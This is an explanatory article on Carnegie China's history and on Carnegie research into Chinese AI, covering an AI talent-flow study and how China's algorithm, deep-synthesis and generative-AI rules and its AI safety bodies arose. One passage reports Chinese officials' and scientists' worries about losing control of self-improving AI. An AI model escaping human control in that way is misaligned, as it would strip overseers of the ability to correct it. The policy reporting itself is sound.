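# Carnegie China's analysis of Chinese technology and AI policy

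## Carnegie's China centre and its move from Beijing to Singapore

Carnegie China is the China centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington-based think tank that Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910 and that now has centres in several world regions. Carnegie China publishes research on China's regional and global role and brings Chinese, American and Southeast Asian experts together for unofficial talks. It opened in Beijing in 2010 as the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a joint venture with Tsinghua University. Its office is now in Singapore, according to *Damien Ma*, the Carnegie Endowment's biography of the centre's current director.

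The centre took up artificial intelligence late. Most of Carnegie's best-known work on Chinese AI comes from a separate group in Washington, the China AI Initiative. The two share a parent organisation and a website, and one executive was involved in both for a time, so it is easy to credit the wrong one.

### The partnership with Tsinghua

In April 2010 the Carnegie Endowment (2010) announced a cooperative agreement with Tsinghua's School of Humanities and Social Sciences. The Beijing centre added to Carnegie's locations in Washington, Moscow, Beirut and Brussels, as part of a plan to turn an American institute into what its leaders called a global think tank. Paul Haenle, who had handled China policy on the National Security Council staffs of Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, was the founding director. Tsinghua supplied the deputy director, Zhao Kejin, and the president of the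 management board, the international relations scholar Yan Xuetong.

The centre's first team also included Michael Pettis, who worked on China's economy and financial markets; Lora Saalman, who worked on its nuclear weapons policy; and Zhou Dadi, a former head of a government energy institute, who worked on energy and climate. The founding agenda covered arms control, trade, climate and regional security problems such as North Korea and Iran, but not technology policy.

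Much of the centre's work consisted of dialogues. "Track 2" dialogues bring together scholars and former officials who do not represent a government, while "track 1.5" dialogues also include some serving officials. Participants can try out ideas that a diplomat could not voice, then pass on those that seem useful to people in office. Haenle (2015), in *A Reference Point for Internationalizing Chinese Think Tanks*, gave an example of how he thought this worked. He and a Carnegie colleague, Douglas Paal, had published an article suggesting that Obama and Xi Jinping meet away from their capitals to get to know each other. Haenle credited the article with influencing White House efforts to arrange the two presidents' summit at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013. This is Haenle's own account of his influence, and such claims are hard for outsiders to check.

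The meetings continued when official relations worsened. In 2021 the centre held more than ten with the Asia Society and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *2021 Annual Report*.

Haenle also hosted a podcast, *China in the World*. The episodes on ChinaFile's *Carnegie China* page cover North Korea, trade, the war in Ukraine and Sri Lanka's debt. Technology came up mainly as another dispute between Washington and Beijing. For instance, an episode recorded after the 2022 US midterm elections came soon after new American export controls on semiconductors. Export controls are government limits on selling specified technology abroad. In writing about Chinese AI, the term mostly means US limits on exporting advanced chips, and the tools for making them, to China.

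The centre did have one formal tie to AI in these years. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, lists it as a non-profit partner on its *Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy* page. The entry is undated, and its description of the centre mentions dialogue and "common global challenges" but not AI. Membership connected the centre to a debate about AI, but it is weak evidence that the centre had a research programme on the subject.

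### A new name, then a new base

The centre changed its name before it moved from Beijing to Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment's 2021 annual report, which covers events up to the middle of December that year, still called it the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center and counted Beijing among the Endowment's six global centres. ChinaFile's description, last updated on 9 August 2022, calls it Carnegie China, so the name changed in the eight months between. ChinaFile also lists podcast episodes from early 2021 under the new name, but they appear to have been relabelled later. The Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* lists Haenle as director of "Carnegie China".

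The move took longer and has no single date. Haenle set up the Singapore centre in 2023, and Caixin's *Paul Haenle*, a biography from that year, lists him as a visiting fellow at the National University of Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* says the centre "is now registered in Singapore" and will base its business operations there. Even then Carnegie had not left Beijing altogether, as the menu on its websites in December 2024 still described Carnegie China as having "Activities in Singapore and Beijing, China".

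The Carnegie Endowment gave a strategic reason for the move. It wrote in 2024 that it had shifted its operating model to become a China-focused centre with roots in East Asia as a whole and to engage a wider range of Asian voices. The passage mentions no pressure from the Chinese authorities and no difficulty with Tsinghua, although the same report describes the "forced closure" of Carnegie's Moscow centre after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Carnegie may have left out political considerations in the Beijing decision, since it still holds meetings in China and has reason to be tactful, but a claim that Beijing pushed it out would need other evidence.

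### What each city offers a researcher

The case for basing the centre in Beijing rested on access. Founders Pledge's *Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy*, a recommendation to philanthropists, described it as the only English-language foreign policy think tank in China. The charity argued that unofficial ("track 2") dialogues between great powers could bring large benefits with little downside, and that other funders neglected them. American foundations had recently given less than $4 million a year to such work. But Founders Pledge was also a donor, and the Carnegie Endowment lists it as giving Carnegie China between $25,000 and $99,999 in the year to June 2022.

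Haenle's personal reasons were similar. In *Why veteran US diplomat Paul Haenle moved to China*, he told Catherine Wong of the *South China Morning Post* that he had liked the idea of building a centre with Chinese partners, and that a think tank let him influence policy from outside government.

The centre's access came with constraints, which Haenle himself described most clearly in the 2015 interview. He said that eleven of the centre's fourteen Beijing scholars were Chinese, which kept "Chinese priorities in mind". The staff coordinated with Tsinghua so that the university had an equal part in setting the agenda and approved of the centre's activities. They also followed their Chinese scholars' guidance to "avoid and navigate sensitivities". Haenle was speaking to a Chinese outlet and presented these arrangements as a strength, and he named no topic that the centre had dropped. Still,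 the host university had a say in what the centre did, which is relevant to anyone reading its work from those years. This may hardly matter for a study of trade with Venezuela, for example, but it could matter a lot for a study of how the Communist Party controls online speech, which is where a good deal of Chinese AI regulation starts.

Tsinghua remained a partner after the centre moved to Singapore, but it was one of several. The Carnegie Endowment reported that in the autumn of 2024 the centre held dialogues and other meetings with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the Shanghai Institutes, and two Singaporean bodies, the East Asian Institute and the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies. The centre also gained scholars from China's neighbours. But if Founders Pledge was right that the centre's special value lay in working from inside China, the centre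 lost some of that value when it moved. Tong Zhao, its nuclear specialist, used to work in Beijing and now does his research in Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *About Carnegie China*. Pettis has stayed in Beijing, where he teaches at Peking University.

Distance from Beijing hinders some kinds of research more than others. Chinese regulations, standards and policy plans are mostly public, so someone who reads Chinese can study them anywhere. But finding out why a ministry dropped a clause from a draft usually means talking to people who were close to the decision, which is much easier in Beijing.

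### From foreign policy to technology

After the renaming, the centre focused first on Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2022 that the centre had taken on Chong Ja Ian and Evan Laksmana to study how countries in the region were responding to US–China tension, and that the podcast had begun to include more experts from Singapore and its neighbours. On its "about" page, the Endowment says the centre's long-term aim is to become a leading hub for analysis of relations between China and Southeast Asia. None of the eight experts on that page is an AI specialist. They are Pettis, Zhao and six scholars whose subjects include maritime security, China's economic diplomacy and the foreign policies of small states.

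Evan Feigenbaum, a Carnegie vice president, was running the centre in 2024. Damien Ma took over as director on 3 December 2025, based in Singapore. He had led MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute that had published a tracker of the world's top AI researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's announcement, *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025), lists his fields as political economy, technology and energy. In it, Ma called the phrase "rise of China" anachronistic because China had already arrived as a power, and said he wanted to examine the effects of that arrival up close.

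In October 2026, the centre's home page led with three items: Pettis on the Plaza Accord, Zhao on nuclear relations, and a feature on the global competition for AI talent. Carnegie China's writers on AI are Ma and his colleague Binyi Yang. The centre also continues its older work, including a three-way meeting in 2026 of think tanks from China, the United States and Southeast Asia. AI is a new line of work there, and it largely reflects what Ma brought with him.

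### Who at Carnegie writes about Chinese AI

While the centre was turning towards Southeast Asia, Carnegie was building its AI expertise in Washington. Matt Sheehan joined the Washington-based Asia Program in 2022 to study China's AI ecosystem and technology policy. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the program received a large grant that year from an unnamed major US foundation for research on the same subjects.

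This work led to the China AI Initiative, which Sheehan directs with Scott Singer. It is part of two Washington programmes, the Asia programme and the Technology and International Affairs programme. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page lists a team of ten who use Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data to study subjects ranging from industrial policy and robotics to AI regulation and biosecurity. Singer also convenes track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, so the Washington group has its own channel on AI for unofficial diplomacy, which has traditionally been the China centre's work.

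Several terms recur in the group's writing. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, and Sheehan and Singer have written on what its success revealed about US–China competition. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and has led on AI rules, so it is central to Sheehan's papers on how those rules are made.

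Carnegie China and the Carnegie Endowment's Asia Program used to be less clearly separate than they are now. At the 2010 launch, the Endowment called the Beijing centre part of the program, and ChinaFile still described Carnegie China that way in 2022. Feigenbaum oversaw Asian studies from Washington and for a time also directed Carnegie China. When Carnegie's senior staff chose notable work from 2023, Feigenbaum's pick for Asia was a Sheehan paper on AI regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Sheehan has also spoken at the Rajaratnam School in Singapore, and Carnegie China's home page shows photographs of the talk, but none of this makes his papers the centre's work.

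Carnegie's publication pages usually show which centre an item belongs to in a small label directly above the title. The logo at the top of the page is a poor guide because Carnegie runs the same item on several of its sites. A copy of the Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025), for example, appears under the Carnegie Europe banner, but the label above its title reads "Carnegie China". Some copies also expose page data in which "centers" can list several units while "primaryCenter" gives just one. On the Endowment's own China site, the "primaryCenter" entry for the Ma announcement is also Carnegie China. The 2010 launch announcement, by contrast, now carries the Carnegie China logo, but its primary centre is the Endowment. The author's biography is a sensible second check, since it normally names a programme.

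Carnegie states in its publications that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that the views are the authors' own. This holds whichever unit publishes a study. Two Carnegie scholars can therefore disagree about export controls without either contradicting an institutional position, and attributing an argument to Carnegie itself is nearly always wrong.

A similar rule covers donors, who get no prior approval of drafts and no influence over findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie*. Carnegie publishes their names each year. For the year to June 2022, it listed Exxon Mobil, Dow Chemical, the Chinese subsidiaries of Audi and Mitsubishi, and Norway's foreign ministry among Carnegie China's supporters. The Asia Program's supporters included the Ford Foundation, Open Philanthropy and Taiwan's representative office in the United States. Readers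 can use the lists to see who had an interest in a subject, but only a study's evidence can help them judge whether the rule held in that study.

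## Counting where top AI researchers come from and work

Carnegie China's main work on AI so far is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. It compares where leading AI researchers took their first degrees with where they work now. Ma and Yang found that 41% of the researchers in their sample worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the United States had led by 46% to 27%.

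The direction of that change is fairly certain. It happened because China now produces far more of these researchers than it used to, and more of them make their careers there. Few of the leading Chinese researchers in America have gone home, and hardly anyone has moved to China from another country.

### How the count works

The study continues the Global AI Talent Tracker, which Ma's former think tank, MacroPolo, launched in 2020. Before joining Carnegie, Matt Sheehan wrote the first edition with Ishan Banerjee, according to the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*. They counted researchers as leading if they had papers at NeurIPS, a large and selective annual machine learning conference.

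MacroPolo repeated the count for the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and described researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. This label is based on the conference's acceptance rate, which was 25.6% that year. But an acceptance rate compares papers only with other submissions, so it loosely indicates where a person ranks in the field. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the series.

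Each edition classifies researchers by origin and workplace. Origin is the country where a researcher earned their undergraduate degree, so a "Chinese-origin" researcher is someone whose first degree is from a university in China, whatever their nationality. Workplace is based on the researcher's current affiliation. A country's retention rate is the share of researchers with that origin who now work there.

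NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for 2025. Ma and Yang took career histories from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details. They used only authors whose histories ran from first degree to current employer, as Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. AI coding tools helped to process the records, and people checked the results. The final sample was 10,280 authors, or 40% of the total. The figure of 10,280 comes from *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of an article Ma wrote for the *Washington Post*.

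The table shows the new results beside those from earlier editions. The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up study from Carnegie's Washington office.

| NeurIPS year | Chinese origin | Work in China | Work in the US | China's retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022, MacroPolo's figures | 47% | 28% | 42% | – |
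| 2022, Ma and Yang's figures | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

### Where China's 41% comes from

In the 2025 sample, 57% of researchers were of Chinese origin, and 69% of those worked in China. About 39% of the sample were therefore of Chinese origin and working in China, which is nearly all of the 41% who worked there. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares to one decimal place, 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States. On those figures, only about 100 of the roughly 4,200 researchers in China took their first degree in another country. Some of them may be Chinese citizens who went abroad for that degree and came back.

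To recruit more widely, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants over the past two years, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). So far these efforts have had little visible effect on the count.

By contrast, only 13% of the sample took a first degree in the United States. Of those, 89% stayed to work, and they make up about 12 percentage points of the 34% of the sample working there. About two-thirds of the researchers in the country, some 2,300 people, took their first degrees elsewhere.

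Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Subtracting each country's origin share from its workplace share and multiplying by the sample size gives nearly the same results, a gain of about 2,180 for the United States and a loss of about 1,690 for China. Rounding explains the small differences. The published figures are therefore totals over whole careers rather than one year's migration, and they count someone who left Beijing for a doctorate twenty years ago the same as someone who left last spring.

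The share of authors working in China rose by about 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Roughly half of the rise came from Chinese graduates making up a larger proportion of authors, and half from those graduates becoming more likely to work in China. The American share fell, but the conference more than doubled in size in that time. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of authors working in the United States grew by around 60%, while the number in China more than tripled.

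The United States also remains the main destination for researchers who move abroad. Ma and Yang counted 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. Chinese graduates' share of the American research workforce rose by four points. In 2022 they made up 38% of top researchers at US organisations, according to Paulson Institute figures in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If that is the right baseline, the share is now about 42%, against about 35% for people with American first degrees. The share could rise even as more Chinese researchers stayed at home, because the pool of Chinese graduates has grown so much.

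Elsewhere in Asia, South Korea kept 77% of its researchers, and its technology institute KAIST rose twelve places to third in the ranking of institutions. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University both entered the top twenty. Europe kept 60% of its researchers, and ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking. MacroPolo warned in *Regional Dives* that its samples for some countries and regions were very small, so part of Singapore's rise could be noise in the 2022 baseline.

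### The researchers who were already in America

Sheehan and his colleague Sophie Zhuang examined whether leading Chinese researchers had been leaving the United States. Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, exactly 100 were of Chinese origin and at US institutions at the time. Sheehan and Zhuang used public sources such as LinkedIn and personal websites to find where each of them worked in 2025.

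Eighty-seven were still at US institutions. Of these, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* reports the same percentage for a broader group. It found that 87% of leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad were still at US-based institutions in September 2022.

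With only 100 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's Beijing lab could still count as having stayed at a US institution.

Neither problem is big enough to explain the contrast with the 2026 study, but the results are compatible because the studies counted different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group who had all moved to America by 2019. Ma and Yang counted whoever published in 2025, including people who were still undergraduates in 2019. A student who chose a doctorate at Tsinghua over one at Stanford in 2021 raises China's share in Ma and Yang's count but cannot appear in Sheehan and Zhuang's. We would expect both results if America has kept most of the researchers it had but attracted a smaller proportion of each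 new cohort. Sheehan and Zhuang had already seen signs of this in the 2022 data and described it as a potentially ominous trend for the United States.

Researchers who studied abroad and came back count as retained, so a high retention rate does not mean that researchers never left. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers credited on seven papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and found that over half had never held an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned home. These findings seem to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because the samples differ. Hoover started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so it would miss most of those who had settled in America.

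The returnees can also have an influence out of proportion to their number. One of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and went back to China to found Moonshot AI. Many American start-ups now use the company's open-weight Kimi models. Two others took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

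### How well NeurIPS measures talent

Ma and Yang give every author equal weight, so the founder of a major laboratory counts the same as the seventh author of a minor paper. This probably favours China. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) reports that in 2022, Chinese-origin researchers made up 47% of MacroPolo's whole sample but only 26% of roughly the top 2%, where Americans made up 28%. The Chinese-origin share of this top group had risen from about a tenth in 2019 and may well have risen further since 2022. The United States was still by far the most common place for the group to work. None of the six takeaways in the 2026 study covers this narrower group, so they don't show whether China also leads there.

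Looser definitions give China a bigger lead. 凤凰网 reports that the research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. That is more than three to one, compared with about 1.2 to one among the NeurIPS authors.

Counting conference authors also misses people whose employers publish little. Someone who spends the year training a frontier model at OpenAI may publish no papers. *The Economist* analysed the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese university, well below the Chinese share of US-based NeurIPS authors. But half the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Google lost first place in the institution ranking to Peking University, which might be due as much to what Google chooses to publish as to whom it employs.

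Sheehan and Zhuang use the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a "rough proxy" for origin. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, grew up in Sichuan but counts as American because she took her first degree at Princeton. Kaiming He, who co-wrote one of the most cited papers of the century, counts as Chinese because he went to Tsinghua, though he now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. The proxy works well for one purpose, identifying people who came to America after university and so depended on its visas for graduate students.

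The change in sampling is a more serious concern. For 2019, MacroPolo chose 175 papers at random and looked up all their authors. For 2025, Ma and Yang used only authors with complete OpenReview profiles. Their sample is so large that chance errors are tiny, but authors who fill in their profiles may differ from those who don't. China's overall lead would disappear if the United States led by a little over four points among the 60% of authors left out.

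That is plausible. *The Economist* found that 51% of authors at the same conference had started out in China, six points below Ma and Yang's figure. With a 51% origin share and the same retention rate, China's workplace share would be about 36%, close to the American 34%. The seven-point lead is therefore much less certain than China's rise, which is well supported by other counts. *The Economist* put retention at nearly 70%, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, and reported in *China is winning the AI talent race* that more of the 2025 papers had lead authors in China than in either America or Europe. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) avoided the sampling problem by analysing every accepted paper. They named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs.

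Sources also disagree about the 2022 baseline. MacroPolo originally put the workplace shares at 42% for the United States and 28% for China, and Sheehan and Zhuang use those numbers. Ma and Yang give 46% and 27% for the same year, and the reason for the change is unclear. One guess is that the newer figures count researchers by their employer's headquarters instead of their own location, which would shift the shares in this direction because American companies run laboratories abroad. With the older figures, the American lead in 2022 was 14 points instead of 19, which makes the reversal smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

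### Visas for Chinese graduate students

Ma and Yang say more Chinese researchers are likely staying in China because its booming AI industry offers them jobs and because tighter visa rules make it harder to study in America. Their data can't separate the two effects. Visa policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because mobility was already falling more widely. MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, to 42%. Nearly all Indian researchers had gone abroad in 2019, but a fifth worked in India in 2022, which restrictions on Chinese students can't explain.

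Still, Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays from 2018 onwards and a series of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

In his *Washington Post* article, as summarised by 凤凰网, Ma called on the United States to revoke a proclamation from Donald Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students. He argued that America's rapid progress in AI depends heavily on talent from China. The case for focusing on graduate students is strong, because people tend to settle where they take their higher degrees, so a student refused entry will probably never work in the United States. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, reported by MIT Technology Review, 80% of researchers who attended graduate school in the United States stayed there to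 work, and 90% of those who attended it in China stayed in China.

Sheehan and Zhuang also want more certainty over visas, along with research grants and more investment in American high schools. According to Stan, the Trump administration has instead proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners.

Those who want fewer Chinese students mostly cite security. The Center for Immigration Studies, an American think tank that favours lower immigration, claimed in August 2026 that a continued fall in student visas for Chinese and Indian nationals would "greatly benefit American students and our national security". It also linked Chinese students to espionage, according to Global Times' *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026), a hostile editorial in a Chinese state newspaper. A Fox News opinion piece, *If China targeted our elections,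 why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), called for major cuts on similar grounds. ChinaFile's *The Right Way to Bring Chinese STEM Talent Back to the U.S.* (2021) accepted that illicit technology transfer was a legitimate concern, but judged many of the restrictions far broader than necessary.

Counts of researchers can address only some of these worries. The 87 who stayed are good evidence against the fear that America trains people who then go home to build its rival's AI, though Yang Zhilin's case shows that a single departure can be a significant loss. The talent data can't confirm or rule out the risk of espionage, which takes very few people and doesn't show up in job histories.

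They do help in assessing what the United States loses by excluding Chinese researchers. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in US foreign policy, argued in a March 2026 brief that limiting access risks weakening America's research system more than it harms China. That argument is stronger now that more Chinese researchers stay in China. Ten years ago, a Chinese student who could not get into the United States had few other places to do leading AI research. Such a student can now do it in Beijing, so refusing a visa may simply lead a researcher to join a Chinese laboratory.

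## Tracing how China writes AI rules and organises AI safety work

Carnegie's Washington group studies China's AI rules through documents and interviews. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls his method "reverse engineering". He breaks a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for where each one came from.

Unusual phrases are the best clues to where a rule came from. Someone who reads Chinese can search state newspapers for early uses of "algorithmic recommendation", see which company the articles attacked, and follow the phrase through expert commentary and agency papers until it appears in a draft. The last steps mostly happen in private, so Sheehan also spoke to people who had advised the drafters.

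He sorts the influences on a rule into four layers, which he calls a policy funnel:

1. Events in the world, such as a new app or a scandal, create a demand for policy.
2. Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology determine whether officials see the event as a problem, and of what kind.
3. In the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over solutions.
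4. Party and state agencies write the text and bargain over it.

Ideas often move up the funnel as well as down. Sheehan thinks the last two layers mostly shaped China's AI rules, and that Xi set a general direction without managing the details. State media did not credit Xi with directing the rules, and the rules lack the uncompromising character of policies he took over, such as zero-COVID. This argument relies partly on what state media left out. Sheehan provides stronger evidence by tracing particular clauses to people well below Xi.

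### Three rules and a registry

The first rule covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what appears in a news feed or a list of trending topics. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows the rule back to the news app Toutiao. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, founder of Toutiao's parent company, ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that month that algorithms made such editors more necessary. In April 2018 the internet regulator, the CAC, ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

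The CAC published a draft rule in August 2021 and a final version in December. The text does not use the term "artificial intelligence". Platforms must promote "mainstream" values and manually intervene in their lists of hot topics. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags that platforms use to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Companies may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination.

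The second rule, from November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. Providers must watermark all of it and conspicuously label anything that might mislead the public. They must register users under their real names and remind anyone who edits another person's face or voice to get that person's consent. The rule also bans fake news.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the agencies signed this rule. The rule technically covered chatbots, but its drafters had been worried about deepfakes, so the CAC issued a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023. The draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no language model of the time could guarantee. Sheehan's first paper came out on 10 July, while the draft was still under debate. The final version followed later that month, and a note now attached to the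 paper describes it as "significantly less restrictive". *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle that would explain the change, in which control and growth have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017 and the balance shifts with how China's leaders see the country's technology and economy.

All three rules use the algorithm registry. Companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file basic details and an assessment of the algorithm's security within ten working days of starting a service. Some companies have had to file more than five times for a single app. The public sees only a short summary. Using screenshots in a user manual on the registry's website, Sheehan worked out that the CAC also requires companies to list their training datasets and declare any biometric data.

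The registry began as a record and came to work more like a licence. In 2023, without any change in the written procedure, regulators started withholding acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe enough. That October, a standards body drafted specific tests. Less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable, and over 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The security assessments and most exchanges between companies and regulators are private, so outsiders know much more about what the rules require than about how strictly the CAC applies them.

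Sheehan found two possible sources for the registry. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, called for one in 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Later, an expert the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. New York's directory helps citizens oversee their government, whereas China's registry covers private companies, and the state learns far more from it than the public does.

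The three rules remain the foundation, but China has added rules on facial recognition, as well as technical standards for labelling AI-generated content. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI that creates no new legal requirements. China has also banned AI partners for minors, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

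Sheehan's method has been less reliable for forecasting. In 2023 he thought a draft of a comprehensive national AI law could appear that year or the next. In February 2024 he wrote that China was still debating whether to have one.

### How a magazine article became Article 20

Most of the rule on recommendation algorithms fits the CAC's job of policing online content. An exception is Article 20, under which companies that use algorithms to assign work must protect workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set their orders and schedules.

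Sheehan traces it to "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an article the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. China had about six million food-delivery drivers, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98% of the market. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that drivers ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, who had built on American research into algorithms and culture.

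It spread quickly. Ele.me responded by letting customers offer to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. In July 2021 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies told the platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC published its draft rule, which included protections for workers.

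A sequence like this could be a coincidence, but advisers who had worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry over it were the reason for the clause. That makes this the best-supported link in his paper. (The paper is less clear about when the clause went in. One passage groups it with changes made between the draft and the final version, while the chronology puts it in the August draft.)

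The CAC's drafting process gives outsiders several chances to influence a text. One of its bureaus leads the work and may consult more than a hundred experts, some of whom write passages. The draft goes to the other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries. Agencies that co-sign can add clauses. Sheehan thinks this is how a ban on monopolistic uses of algorithms got into the final rule, since China's antitrust regulator joined as a signatory at that stage.

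The term "deep synthesis" can be traced fairly clearly to Tencent, which owns film, games and streaming businesses. The early public debate was about "deepfakes", and it took off in February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a television drama. In May 2020 Tencent's research arm published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific label and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The new term had never appeared in state media before then, but in January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft regulation. Sheehan calls the route it took a mystery. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have adopted it on their own. The report may also have partly backfired, because the regulators took Tencent's broad definition along with its milder name, and so covered far more than face-swapping.

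Article 20 had some effect on the companies. An engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan claims in its registry filing that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan did not try to measure whether drivers are better off, but he cites anecdotal evidence that their work is still gruelling. While the government was writing these protections, the police were detaining drivers who led strikes.

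### What officials mean by AI safety

The same method gives weaker evidence on whether Chinese leaders worry about catastrophic risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. One difficulty is that *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of loss of control, hackers or banned political speech, and readers can tell which only from context.

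In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) argued that concern about extreme risks had spread from elite scientists towards the top of the Communist Party. In 2021 Gao Wen, who runs a major laboratory and had taught the Politburo about AI, co-wrote a paper warning that a self-improving AI would by default end in catastrophe. That September an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a summit in Britain, though it may have done so mainly to keep its seat at international talks.

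Sheehan's most important evidence is a clause in the July 2024 decision of the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The clause calls for an AI safety supervision and regulation system. The decision lists this next to food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan reasonably concluded that the clause was about large-scale threats to the public and not censorship.

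It is harder to tell which threats the leaders had in mind. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. An article in the *People's Daily* came closer to frontier risks and called for research on keeping large models controllable, but a provincial official from Jiangsu wrote it, so it is modest evidence of what the top leadership thought.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

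Sheehan suggested watching whether China would set up its own version of the British and American AI safety institutes. China launched one in Paris in February 2025. The main study of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs programme published the study.

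The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, State Council adviser Xue Lan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been its main public voice.

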